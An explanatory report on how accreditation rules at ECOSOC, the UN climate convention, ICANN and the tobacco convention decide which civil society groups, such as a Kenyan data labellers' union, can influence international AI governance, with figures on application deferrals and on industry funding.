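# How accreditation rules for civil society decide whose values reach AI governance

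## What accreditation is and where it matters for AI

Accreditation is a formal decision that lets an outside organisation take part in an international body or meeting. Only governments vote in most such bodies, but trade unions, charities, campaign groups and research institutes also attend to submit papers, speak when the chair allows it and lobby delegates between sessions. These groups are usually called civil society organisations (CSOs), meaning nonprofits independent of government and business. UN rules use the somewhat wider term nongovernmental organisation (NGO), which can include a nonprofit association of companies.

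Most groups admitted are observers, who have no vote and often only limited rights to speak and submit papers. In an overview of its committees, the UNFCCC, the UN's climate convention, defines an observer as "just following the meetings with occasional chances to speak". Modalities are the rules for a particular meeting, including who may attend and what they may do there.

Many of these rules are still undecided for AI. The UN General Assembly set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and the UN has not yet published the registration requirements for its second session, in May 2027. Older bodies have been setting accreditation rules for decades, and their records are the main evidence on the effects of each choice.

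### Why it matters which groups get in

It matters which civil society groups an organiser admits because they want different things from AI policy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because of the risks such systems might pose to humanity. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and three co-authors replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored existing harms such as the exploitation of workers. Both organisations are nonprofits with an obvious interest in AI, so an organiser with one seat left would be choosing between two views of what AI governance is for.

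These workers include data labellers, who sort, describe and check the material from which AI systems learn. Many of them work in Kenya. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan labellers who often earn just a few dollars a day, and whose Data Labelers Association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. They also face a bill in the Kenyan parliament that would prevent workers from suing tech companies, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*. Its sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, answers that labour law would still apply, that Kenya has to compete for outsourcing work, and that the proposals came from industry.

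Workers' bodies all oppose the bill as it stands but have asked for different remedies. The association's president, Joan Kinyua, opposed its passage at a press event in August 2025, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. The national trade union federation wanted the Senate to recall and review it, according to The Star's *Atwoli calls for Senate review of Business Laws Amendment Bill* (2025). By July 2026 the bill had reached the National Assembly, and gig workers' leaders were asking for changes to three clauses, as Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. The larger disagreement is with the outsourcing industry, which the label "NGO" does not exclude. The climate convention bars companies from observer status but admits their associations, and the International Chamber of Commerce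 coordinates the business group there, according to Climate Policy Info Hub. An outsourcing association could therefore apply for accreditation in the same way as a labellers' union.

Police face recognition in the UK is a milder case. In June 2026, digital rights groups sent the Home Office, the interior ministry, the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted in a planned law on the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026) reports that two months later eight groups asked that force to halt live face recognition. A group could consistently want both a halt now and legal limits on any later use. Still, an official who asks "civil society" for its view will find a request for limits in one letter and for a halt in the other. The Home Office chose limits. Its *Stronger laws for police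 using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised safeguards and an independent watchdog, and credited the technology with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. A crime victims' group that gave weight to that claim might well ask for wider use.

An affected people's organisation is run by the people who bear the effects of a policy, rather than by others who speak on their behalf. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes the launch in late November 2026 of Data Workers United, a global network. Data workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, the US and Germany are behind it, along with DAIR and the Berlin NGO Superrr. The money comes from a philanthropic organisation in the network of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. It is not obvious whether an admissions officer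 would count this as workers speaking for themselves.

### Three bodies with long records

The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) is the UN organ for economic and social questions. The UN Charter lets it consult NGOs, which it does by granting them consultative status, a standing accreditation that opens many UN meetings. ECOSOC's *The Committee on NGOs* explains that a committee of 19 governments, elected by region for four-year terms, examines each application and makes a recommendation, which the full Council finalises, usually in July. China, Cuba, India, the UK and the US all sit on the 2023–2026 committee, and ECOSOC is therefore a good case for studying what happens when governments do the vetting. ECOSOC's *Resolution 1996/31* (1996) sets out three categories: general status for large organisations with members in many countries, special status for those with competence in a few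 fields, and a Roster for groups that might contribute occasionally. A list from ECOSOC (2023) has 142 organisations with general status, 5,229 with special status and 966 on the Roster.

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the treaty under which governments negotiate on climate, chiefly at a yearly Conference of the Parties (COP). By December 2021 it had admitted more than 2,900 NGOs, far too many for its staff to deal with one by one. It therefore allocates places and speaking time through constituencies, which are recognised groupings of these organisations. According to UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022), business and environmental groups organised first. Local governments followed in 1995, indigenous peoples in 2001, researchers in 2003, trade unions in 2008 (thirteen years after the first COP), and women's and youth groups in 2011. Farmers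 still had only provisional standing in 2022. This record is useful for seeing which interests get their own channel, and when.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, gives civil society votes, unlike the UN bodies. It is the nearest precedent if AI forums ever offer civil society voting seats. ICANN's *GNSO Council* lists 21 members, 20 of them with a vote, on the council that governs policy for generic domains such as .com. The council has two houses. One has seven votes: three for the registries that run domains, three for the registrars that sell them, and one for an independent appointee. The other has thirteen: six for commercial users, six for noncommercial groups, and one for an appointee. Noncommercial groups therefore hold 6 of the 20 votes, all in the second house, where they are one short of a majority.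 Under ICANN's published rules for the noncommercial group, its members, both individuals and organisations, decide their council representation by direct vote.

### One union's way in

A union of data-labelling workers in Nairobi that wanted a say in an international agreement on AI might go through the stages below. They combine the rules of ECOSOC and the UNFCCC, which together cover most of what an AI forum might copy, but no single forum uses exactly these stages.

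The union must first be eligible, which depends largely on documents. ECOSOC requires two years of existence, a headquarters with an executive officer, a democratically adopted constitution, and money that comes mainly from members. A group with other funding must explain its sources to the committee's satisfaction. The UNFCCC requires a certificate of registration, proof of nonprofit status under national law, a financial statement, the names of all donors over the last two years, and recent evidence of competence in the subject. UNFCCC (2025) excludes individuals and for-profit entities. A few hundred labellers who organise through a chat group and have not registered are therefore ineligible. Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to form a group at all, because workers who are not allowed to discuss their jobs have trouble finding one another.

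Next, somebody vets the application. This is necessary because some applicants are government-organised NGOs (GONGOs), which are registered as NGOs but created or controlled by a government. A forum that admits them as civil society gives that government a second voice. But vetting takes time, and whoever does it can make it take longer. A UN transcript of a 2026 session of ECOSOC's committee records India asking one applicant how it managed its administration when it spent more than it earned. The chair said the question would go to the organisation and moved on to the next name. The UN's *Procedure for NGOs applying for consultative status with ECOSOC* explains that the committee may defer a case to its next session while an answer is pending. One government's question can therefore be enough to cause a deferral. The UNFCCC leaves the checking to its secretariat, which is short of resources,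 and its *How to obtain observer status* warns of waits of six to seven years in some cases.

Governments may then get a chance to object. Under a no-objection procedure, a forum admits an applicant unless a government objects. The climate convention's COP admits an applicant unless a third of the governments present object, and no COP has yet refused an organisation that the secretariat recommended. Organisers of the April 2026 UN Crime Congress sent governments a list of the NGO applicants without consultative status, according to a notice in CoNGO's *Take Action*. ECOSOC admits national organisations only after consulting the country concerned, though the applicant may reply. For the Nairobi union, that country is Kenya, where the union may be campaigning against a bill that powerful senators support.

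Once admitted, the union can join a constituency, which at the UNFCCC would naturally be the one for trade unions. Membership can bring speaking slots in plenary, extra badges when space is tight, advance information and invitations to small workshops. In a forum with a single civil society group, the labellers would have to share these benefits with much larger digital rights organisations.

Once admitted, the union must still register its delegates by a deadline for every session and get them badges. A body that is short of space sets a quota of badges for each organisation or constituency. Delegates must also be able to travel, and people who earn a few dollars a day cannot afford a visa, a hotel and a return flight from Nairobi to Geneva or New York. In 2026, the UN Dialogue did use voluntary contributions to support selected participants from developing countries.

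NGOs at a UN conference then need the agreement of the chair and the body concerned to address the meeting, and may speak only briefly. ECOSOC also circulates written statements to the Council in full, up to 2,000 words for a group with general status and 500 for one with special status. The union would almost certainly have special status, since general status requires broad membership in many countries. A labeller still bound by a non-disclosure agreement may have to leave out the details that would make the testimony useful.

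Last, the union has to be in the room when delegates draft the text, and most NGOs don't get that far. ECOSOC's resolution opens public meetings to NGOs, but states that taking part in a UN conference "does not entail a negotiating role". The union can have status, get a badge and give a speech, and still be outside the room when governments settle the sentence on subcontracted labour.

A group must pass all eight of these stages to influence the outcome, so modest losses at each stage add up quickly. If, for illustration, 80% of the groups that reach each stage pass it, about 17 in 100 pass all eight. At 90% per stage, about 43 do. Groups with fewer resources are more likely to be lost, because each stage requires paperwork, money, patience or a government's goodwill, and a union of low-paid workers can supply less of each than a well-funded institute with an office in Geneva.

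The union can still get its demands into the negotiations without accreditation. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, suggests written submissions, regional consultations, joint statements with other groups and lobbying one's own national delegation. But except in the union's own submissions, someone else decides how to word its demands and which of them to trade away.

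### The main AI forums

Many AI forums describe themselves as multistakeholder, meaning that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all have a recognised role. A multistakeholder forum may still restrict which groups can take part. For example, Global Partners Digital classes the UN Dialogue as multistakeholder but only "partly open". The main international forums as of December 2026 are listed below.

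| Forum | Who convenes it | What it produces | How nongovernmental groups get in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | Co-chairs' summary, not negotiated | Registration for each session, accreditation where it applies; written submissions |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | Yearly scientific assessments | No seats for organisations; 40 experts serve as individuals |
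| AI for Good Global Summit | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Meetings and a standing network | Registration, separate from the Dialogue's |
| UNESCO's work on AI ethics | UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | Non-binding Recommendation of 2021 and an observatory | Official partnership with UNESCO, or invitation |
| AI summit series | A different host government each time | Non-binding declarations | The host's invitation or registration |
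| OECD work on AI | OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Non-binding principles and policy analysis | Advisory bodies for civil society, trade unions and business |
| Council of Europe work on AI | Council of Europe, a European human rights body | A binding treaty | Observer status |
| G7 work on AI | The country holding the yearly presidency | Non-binding principles and a code of conduct | Civil society and labour groups send recommendations |

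## Deciding who may apply

Before writing eligibility criteria, an organiser has to decide whether the forum should favour organisations with expertise, those with many members, or those made up of the people a policy affects. ECOSOC Resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), gives two reasons for consulting NGOs: to obtain expert advice, and to let organisations that "represent important elements of public opinion" express their views. It does not list being affected as a separate reason. Article 7.6 of the climate convention opens admission to any body "qualified in matters covered by the Convention", which is a test of expertise alone. ICANN's Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) comes closest to a body for affected people. Its *Charter* defines its purpose as representing those who register domain names or use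 the internet for noncommercial ends.

### Experts, members and affected people

The argument for requiring expertise is that delegates often know little about the subject. A diplomat negotiating a rule on testing AI models before release needs somebody to explain what such tests can detect. The main objection is that experts can predict what a rule will do but have no special authority to judge whether its benefits justify its harms. An economist might estimate how many outsourcing jobs a minimum wage for data labellers would destroy, but that estimate doesn't determine how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for a decent wage. Tests of expertise also favour people with the time and money to publish. A labeller who has sorted disturbing images for three years knows things about the job that few researchers do, but may have nothing to submit as evidence of competence.

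A large membership suggests that an organisation's representative speaks for other people. A union with 50,000 members has a stronger claim to do so than a think tank with twelve staff, especially if the members can vote the leaders out. But the size of a membership depends partly on how easy people are to organise, which puts data labellers under non-disclosure agreements at a disadvantage. Members may also have joined for help with their pay and never considered the union's position on AI.

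The case for affected people's organisations rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. People tend to notice harm to themselves sooner than outsiders do, and outsiders easily accept harm that falls on others. The principle is particularly strong when decisions affect people in other countries. A labeller in Nairobi who works for American AI companies has no influence over how the American government regulates them, while American voters have some.

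Critics doubt that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision can pick out a definite group. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Avoiding this circularity means including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most subjects, and certainly on AI, is nearly everyone. Robert Nozick had earlier objected that being affected does not create a right to decide: if four men propose to the same woman, her choice affects them all, but none of them gets a vote on it. A weaker version of the principle, that people with unusually large stakes should get a hearing, survives both objections, and a hearing is all that most forums offer. But somebody must still judge whose stakes are large, and people who profit from the current arrangements have large stakes too.

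Whichever groups an organiser favours, someone will object that nobody elected them. A minister can lose office at the next election, while an NGO's director answers to a board and to donors. How much this matters depends on how much power the group gets. At ECOSOC, an unelected group can persuade governments but cannot outvote them. At ICANN, noncommercial groups hold council votes, so it matters much more whom they answer to. Many governments at the UN have not won a free election either, and some people need a hearing abroad because their own government opposes them.

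A forum could let each group qualify through expertise, membership or its members' stake, and ask for different evidence in each case. An institute could submit publications, for example, and a labellers' union could submit testimony from its members.

### Which groups the written criteria remove

The table compares the three sets of criteria.

| Clause | ECOSOC | UNFCCC | NCSG | Groups at risk |
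| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | In line with the UN Charter; an undertaking to support the UN's work | Competence in climate matters | Noncommercial; no test of opinions | Opponents of the body; groups from other fields |
| Legal existence | Headquarters, executive officer, constitution | Government certificates of registration and nonprofit status | Own domain name; no need to incorporate | Unregistered movements; groups banned at home |
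| Age | Two years | One full accounting year | No minimum | New groups |
| Internal democracy | Members control policy | Governing documents only | A representative with formal authority | Institutes without members |
| Money | Mainly from members; donors and amounts disclosed to the committee | Financial statement and confidential donor list | No financial documents | Groups without proper accounts |
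| National groups | Eligible after consultation with the home government | Eligible, except branches of a larger organisation | Eligible | Groups in conflict with their government |
| Individuals | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible | Unaffiliated workers, researchers and activists |

An AI forum that copied ECOSOC's clause on aims would be asking applicants to support its work. A group that thinks nobody should build more powerful AI, or that governments should leave AI alone, might not be able to promise that in good faith. NCSG, by contrast, forbids rejecting applicants for their policy positions, provided they promote noncommercial interests. A forum that wants to learn early who will oppose its conclusions would do better with NCSG's rule. ECOSOC's wording is also vague. *A Practical Guide to the UN Committee on NGOs* (Openshaw and Evans, 2017) points out that the resolution lists general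 criteria and principles without spelling out the requirements, which gives the governments that apply them a lot of discretion.

The UNFCCC has the strictest rule on legal existence. The secretariat accepts only a certificate of registration issued, stamped and signed by a government authority in the country where the group has its headquarters, even if NGOs can operate there without incorporating. This excludes groups banned at home, because the government that banned them also issues the certificates. Such a group could move its headquarters abroad if it can afford to.

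The rule also excludes movements that never set out to become organisations. UNFCCC's *Admission and Registration* gives Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, as an example. The secretariat advises the movement's activists to find a place on the delegation of a government, a UN body or an admitted organisation. So many people now attend this way without really representing the organisation on their badge that the secretariat has questioned whether vetting organisations is worth the resources. NCSG accepts unincorporated groups that operate not for profit. It requires a domain name, which would exclude labellers who organise through a chat group, but a domain name costs little and needs no official approval.

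Age limits are a particular problem in AI, where many relevant groups are new. Data Workers United, which launched in late November 2026, could not apply to ECOSOC until late November 2028. Each year's session considers applications received by 1 June of the previous year, so the committee would first consider the network in 2030. But age limits do keep out groups created for a single meeting. Tobacco Tactics' *History of Interference during COP and MOP* describes the International Network of Nicotine Consumer Organisations (INNCO), which started in June 2016 with the "immediate objective" of gaining a voice at the next conference of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. A two-year rule would have kept INNCO out of that conference but not the next one, in October 2018. One year seems a fair compromise for AI, perhaps with an exemption for new groups that an established union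 or federation will vouch for.

Of the written rules, ECOSOC's clause on internal democracy best answers the complaint that NGOs are unelected. A conference or other representative body must set the organisation's policy, the executive must answer to that body, and members must control both through votes or "other appropriate democratic and transparent decision-making processes". A strict reading would exclude research institutes whose boards appoint their own successors. The UNFCCC asks only for documents that describe how the organisation governs itself. Electing its leaders therefore gives a data labellers' union no advantage at the UNFCCC, but under a strict reading of ECOSOC's rule it would give the union an advantage over most think tanks.

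None of the three texts requires audited accounts. The UNFCCC asks for a statement of one year's income and spending, which a small group can produce if it has kept books. An AI forum that required an audit would be stricter than all three, and would exclude groups for which an auditor's fee is a large part of the budget. The UNFCCC also accepts documents only in the six official UN languages, so a group whose papers are in Portuguese or Swahili has to pay for certified or notarised translations.

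UNFCCC's *Admission of observers* (2025) gives some idea of who struggles with the documents. The secretariat recommended 125 new NGOs for admission to all future sessions. It could not confirm that 17 others, all from Brazil, fully met the requirements, and it proposed admitting them to that year's conference only, because Brazil was the host. Brazil's national confederation of rural workers and family farmers was among the 17, while the Gulf Petrochemical & Chemicals Association was among the 125. The rules do not always favour industry, since the 17 also included a federal university and an Amazonian business association, and the 125 included the movement of Brazil's babassu coconut breakers.

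ECOSOC consults the home government about a national affiliate even when its international parent organisation already has status. The UNFCCC does not consult home governments at this stage, but it will not admit local branches separately, so a Kenyan chapter of a global union would have to attend under its parent's name.

All three bodies also try to keep out government-run organisations. The UNFCCC rejects political parties, local authorities, and organisations that a government set up and that cannot show their independence. ECOSOC is less strict and lets an NGO accept members chosen by a government, as long as committee members judge that this does not interfere with the free expression of the NGO's views.

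The bodies differ most on whether to admit individuals. NCSG admits people who hold a domain name for noncommercial use, internet users mainly concerned with the public interest in domain policy, and staff or members of noncommercial organisations that have not joined. The UN's Global Dialogue does not admit individuals. In AI governance, a rule like NCSG's would help a labeller whose contract makes it risky to organise, or a former employee of an AI laboratory with something to report. However, a company could pack the membership by signing up a hundred sympathisers. NCSG's executive committee can cap the number who join from any one organisation, but a cap works only if people are honest about their affiliations.

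Barring individuals has not kept them out of the climate talks. In a background note, the UNFCCC secretariat observes that constituencies increasingly work with people and groups that the conference has not admitted. It thinks this improves the constituencies' contributions but makes formal admission much less meaningful.

### Exclusion and disclosure of industry money

An applicant can meet every criterion above and still have a conflict of interest, such as funding or ties that give it a reason to work against the purpose of the body it wants to join. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (WHO FCTC), a treaty to reduce smoking, has the toughest rule on this. GATC's *Mythbusters* (2025), a leaflet from a tobacco-control alliance, summarises article 5.3 as requiring governments to protect policymaking from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". WHO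 FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties* applies that article to NGOs seeking observer status.

The convention refuses NGOs that work in only one country, and any that have accepted tobacco industry funding, have a vested interest in the industry or are affiliated with it. WHO FCTC's *Applications for the status of observer to the Conference of the Parties* (2025) lists eight NGO applicants, of which the conference's officers recommended one, a research group at Johns Hopkins University. The report gives five possible grounds for rejecting the other seven but does not specify which applied to which group, so an outsider cannot tell whether No More Butts, for example, was rejected because of its funding or because it worked in a single country. Governments adopted the decision on the first day of the conference. In 2025 only 29 NGOs held observer status, according to WHO FCTC.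 That is about a hundredth of the number at the climate convention, though tobacco is a much narrower subject and the ban on national groups must account for part of the gap.

The hard cases are organisations that represent affected people but have industry ties. INNCO represents users of nicotine products, and its motto is "Nothing about us without us". A foundation funded by Philip Morris gave INNCO grants from November 2018 to March 2023, according to SEATCA's *International Network of Nicotine Consumer Organisations (INNCO)* (2024), a profile by another tobacco-control alliance. The convention had already turned INNCO down in October 2018, so those grants alone cannot explain the refusal.

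Tobacco growers are in a similar position. Tobacco Tactics' *International Tobacco Growers Association* records that the growers' association failed to get observer status for the convention's tenth conference and accused the convention of deliberately excluding farmers' voices. Cigarette companies have used the association as a front group, which is a good reason to distrust it. But growers stand to lose income if people smoke less, and the all-affected principle contains no exception for people whose livelihood is bad for public health. An Indian growers' federation made a similar complaint in Agri Times about the 2025 conference, saying the secretariat had described farmers' interests as "not aligned" with the treaty's objectives. A rule against industry money is easier to defend than one based on a group's interests, because a group can stop taking the money.

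The climate convention relies on disclosure rather than exclusion. Since the 2025 conference, observers can state who funded their participation and declare that they support the convention's objective. Both steps are optional, but UNFCCC's *Changes to the registration system and process* explains that the public list of participants shows when somebody declines. The funding question covers only the immediate source of money for attending, so an institute that pays its own travel costs can truthfully name itself, even if an oil company provides most of its funding. The new questions don't apply to government delegates. Transparency International criticised both the voluntary approach and the focus on observers, since state delegates often conceal their affiliations.

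Experience since then supports that second criticism. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) found that 103 companies and industry associations with records of obstructing climate policy attended the November 2026 conference. Anderson's *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* (2026) reports that most came in through NGOs or on "Party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams. Another 45 were guests of the Turkish hosts, and 31 sat on official negotiating delegations. Stricter rules for NGOs would have closed only one of these routes. *Who controls COP30?* (2025), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, argues for a single enforceable conflict-of-interest framework that covers every participant. By contrast, *UN Fails to Disclose Company Names on Biodiversity Summit Delegates List*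 (Sherrington, Carlile and Wear, 2026) found that the UN biodiversity convention had removed company affiliations from its 2026 delegate list.

An AI forum could exclude groups that take money from AI companies, or admit them with a public label. The best argument for exclusion is that a company funding ten friendly nonprofits gets ten badges and ten chances to speak, even if each group is labeled. Labels also work only if busy delegates read them and know how to interpret them. Demand Climate Justice's *Intervention*, a statement by climate campaigners, likewise says that disclosure "is not enough" at the UNFCCC.

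The comparison with tobacco has limits. The tobacco convention exists to shrink the tobacco market, which makes the industry its opponent almost by definition. Most AI forums aim to make a technology safer and spread its benefits, and they need information that only AI companies have. These companies also pay for some outside research into the dangers of their own systems, and a ban would exclude the people who do it. It is also unclear what counts as AI money. A strict organiser might treat Data Workers United's funding, which is linked to eBay's founder, as tech industry money, and so exclude one of the few international groups that data workers helped to create.

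Labelling therefore looks like the better default for AI, with a stricter rule for groups that companies create or control. NCSG already has such a rule, which excludes associations that advocate for commercial entities, even if they are legally nonprofit. ICANN gives commercial users seats of their own. Every other group should have to disclose its own funders and who paid for its representatives' travel. Publishing every donor's name could endanger groups in countries that punish foreign funding, so a forum might publish only funding from AI companies and keep the rest confidential, as the UNFCCC does with its donor lists. The same duty would have to apply to guests on government badges, or companies would use those badges to avoid disclosure.

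Funding also changes after admission. Observer status at the UNFCCC is "virtually a permanent state of affairs", in the secretariat's words, even for organisations that no longer meet the criteria. The tobacco convention can review any NGO's status at each regular session. An AI forum that relies on labels would need to update them at least that often.

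## Deciding who vets the applicants

Somebody has to check applicants against the written criteria. An organiser can give this job to governments (as ECOSOC does), to the forum's own staff (as the UNFCCC does), or to groups that have already joined. NCSG, ICANN's noncommercial group, gives it to an executive committee of its members.

Governments will have to carry out whatever the forum agrees, which gives them some claim to decide whom they listen to. They can also learn things about an applicant that nobody else can, such as whether the police are investigating its treasurer. But many applicants exist to criticise governments, and a government that vets its own critics has a conflict of interest.

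Staff have less reason than member states to keep critics out, but they work for those states and may hesitate to tell a large contributor that one of its NGOs is a front. They can also be slow, as at the UNFCCC, but those delays don't depend on whom the applicant has criticized.

Peers usually know the field. A digital rights group in Nairobi could probably find out with a few phone calls whether a new labellers' association has any labellers as members. However, peers compete with applicants for grants and speaking slots, and at ICANN new members get votes they may use against the people who admitted them. NCSG's ban on rejecting applicants for their policy positions guards against this, but a committee that dislikes an applicant's views can often find fault with the paperwork instead.

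There is much more evidence on vetting by governments, because ECOSOC's committee goes through applicants by name in meetings that the UN broadcasts.

### How one question defers an application

The committee's 19 seats go to five African states, four Asian, four Latin American and Caribbean, four Western and two Eastern European. It usually meets in January and May. Staff in the UN's NGO Branch first check that an application meets the formal criteria. The chair then reads out the applicant's name and asks for questions. The committee recommends the group for consultative status if no member has a question; otherwise, the application waits for the group's answer.

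A member that doesn't like an applicant's answer can ask another question. *A ‘Global Crackdown on Civil Society’* (Symank, 2017), written during a fellowship at the NGO Branch, points out that Resolution 1996/31 sets no limit on repeated questioning and describes it as the most common way to block a group. Rejecting an applicant outright requires a vote, which carries political risks, so governments mostly prefer to keep asking questions.

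On 29 May 2026 the committee reviewed 29 applicants that had already answered questions during that session, and it asked all 29 another question. According to UN Transcripts (2026), the chair was about to declare the Canadian Bar Association recommended when China asked about its participation in UN meetings in 2025. China also intervened at the last moment on the application of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. When China asked another group about the number and nationality of its members, the chair remarked that the application form already covers this. China replied that the membership might have changed since the group applied in 2018, so the delay became a reason for further delay.

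China asked ten of the 29 questions that morning, including one to the Uyghur Human Rights Project about its budget deficit. Armenia asked seven, at least six of them to groups with Turkish names, and Israel asked a Kuwaiti charity about its projects. One morning is a small sample, but some governments seem to pay most attention to groups linked to their adversaries.

The best-known victim of this method is the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns for Dalits, the people at the bottom of South Asia's caste hierarchy. By 2016 the committee had deferred its application 18 times, which Symank calls the longest deferral of its kind. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*, an article from a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, blames persistent obstruction by India. The network waited 15 years and gained status in 2022, after campaigners bypassed the committee and took the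 case to ECOSOC.

ECOSOC has 54 members and can overrule its committee. In July 2022 the committee recommended 203 groups, and the United States proposed adding six more, among them the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Singh (2022) reports that the proposal passed with 23 votes, without the support of China, India or Russia. Abstentions don't count, so 23 votes were enough. But an applicant can use this route only if a government chooses to sponsor it, and Wikipedia's foundation will find a sponsor more easily than a union of Kenyan data labellers.

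### How long applicants wait

The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva-based NGO that supports activists at the UN, attends the sessions and counts the results. The table combines three of its tallies, from ISHR (2025), *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026) and *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026). The 2025 split between new and deferred applications was calculated from percentages. All figures are for the committee's recommendations.

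| Session | Applications | New ones recommended | Deferred ones recommended | Average further wait if that rate held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–June 2025 | 614 | 144 of 258 (55.8%) | 26 of 356 (7.3%) | About 7 years |
| January 2026 | 618 | 148 of 237 (62.4%) | 66 of 381 (17.3%) | About 3 years |
| May–June 2026 | 463 | 71 of 102 (69.6%) | 19 of 361 (5.3%) | About 9.5 years |

The committee recommends well over half of new applicants at the first attempt, but the rest can wait years. If a deferred applicant has the same chance *p* of getting through at every session, it will wait 1/*p* sessions on average. At a rate of 66 in 381, that is 5.8 sessions, or just under three years at two sessions a year. At 19 in 361, it is 19 sessions, or nine and a half years.

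Assuming a constant chance is crude, because the rate more than doubled between the first two sessions in the table and then fell by more than two-thirds. Pooling all three gives about 10%, or a wait of five years. The rate depends heavily on what a few governments do. The United States accounted for nearly half of the deferrals in mid-2025, ISHR found, but asked no questions in January 2026, which probably helps to explain the jump in approvals.

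Applicants also differ in their chances of approval. Suppose that 100 deferred groups include 50 that forgot a document and have a 34% chance of approval at each session, and 50 that have no chance because some government is determined to keep them out. The overall approval rate would be 17%, which implies an average wait of about three years, but the first 50 would wait about eighteen months on average and the others would wait forever. Because the easy cases leave first, the approval rate for the remaining groups tends to fall even if no government has become stricter.

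Some applicants give up while waiting. In mid-2026 the committee closed 49 applications because the groups had stopped responding. Two of these groups had applied nearly a decade earlier and had answered questions for more than eight years, according to ISHR. The committee closed the applications "without prejudice", according to the UN record, so the groups can apply again.

### Has the committee become stricter?

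NGOs and some Western governments have long accused the committee of taking part in a global crackdown on civil society. Symank tested this with the NGO Branch's own data for 2009 to 2017. Applications to the Branch rose from 143 to 747 a year, but the share that the committee deferred fluctuated without a trend. The share it recommended rose slightly, with a peak of almost 49% in 2014. Symank concluded that there was no evidence that the committee had become more restrictive.

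This is good evidence against a general crackdown in those years, but it doesn't show what has happened since. Adding each year's two sessions together, as Symank did, gives 304 recommendations out of 1,081 applications in 2026, or 28%. The backlog may account for much of the fall from the 2014 peak, because deferred applications made up more than two-thirds of the 2026 total and the committee recommends few of them.

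The total number of deferrals can also stay steady while the mix of groups the committee defers changes. Suppose 500 groups apply each year, 50 of them human rights groups. In the first year the committee defers 200 applications, including 20 from human rights groups. In a later year it again defers 200, but 45 are from human rights groups. The overall deferral rate is 40% in both years, but the rate for human rights groups has risen from 40% to 90%, and the rate for all other groups has fallen from 40% to about 34%.

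Symank acknowledges this limitation, and some of the study's figures suggest that it matters. At the start of 2017, 231 applications were waiting from earlier sessions. Of these, 190 dated from 2015 or 2016, so only 41 groups had been waiting much longer than two years, too few to affect the totals. The six oldest applications all came from groups working on human rights or the claims of a minority. They included the Dalit network, a group concerned with Western Sahara, another for the families of people who disappeared in Algeria, and the Asia Center for Human Rights.

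Six cases can't establish a pattern, and Symank warns against judging the committee's general practice by its most notorious decisions. Still, others who follow the committee have the same impression. According to a statement published by APC, a network of digital rights groups, deferrals fall particularly on groups working on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CIVICUS Lens reports that forty UN human rights experts warned before the April 2026 committee election that members were using accreditation to block human rights organisations. A proper test would mean sorting every application by subject and home country, then comparing the waiting times of groups with equally good paperwork.

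Working on human rights doesn't by itself keep a group out. The 170 groups in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2025 resumed session* (2025) include Data Privacy Brasil and an organisation against torture and enforced disappearance. A group is more likely to run into trouble if it has offended a government that sits on the committee or has allies there. An AI group that writes about privacy in general might pass easily, while one that documents face recognition in Xinjiang should expect many questions.

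### The case for letting governments vet

Governments have a reasonable case for checking who enters the UN, partly to protect their sovereignty. In 2016 Cuba, speaking also for Nicaragua and Venezuela, asked the committee to close the application of the Khmers Kampuchea-Krom Federation, which represents ethnic Khmers from southern Vietnam. Cuba argued that the federation's aims threatened the territorial integrity of a member state, and the committee voted to close the case. As Symank recounts, South Africa said that freedom of speech could not override the UN's founding principles, while the United States complained that the committee had refused to let the group answer the allegations. States understandably don't want to accredit a movement to break one of them up, but a government can describe almost any complaint from a minority as a threat to its territory.

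Security and fraud are better grounds. Consultative status gives a group's representatives passes to UN buildings, and some people abuse it. In January 2026 Algeria accused individuals of "NGO hopping", or appearing for different organisations at the Human Rights Council. A home government may be the only one to know that an applicant is not what it seems. At the same session the committee had just recommended a Philippine group, Transnational Anti-Organized Crime Intelligence Group, when the Philippines stated that the group had lost its certificate of incorporation.

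The committee could not tell whether the Philippines had saved it from a mistake or had made a false claim that could easily hold up a group waiting since January 2018. So it asked the group a question and deferred it for the ninth year in a row, ISHR reports. The Philippines is not a member of the committee. Kenya is not a member either, and it could delay a labellers' union in the same way.

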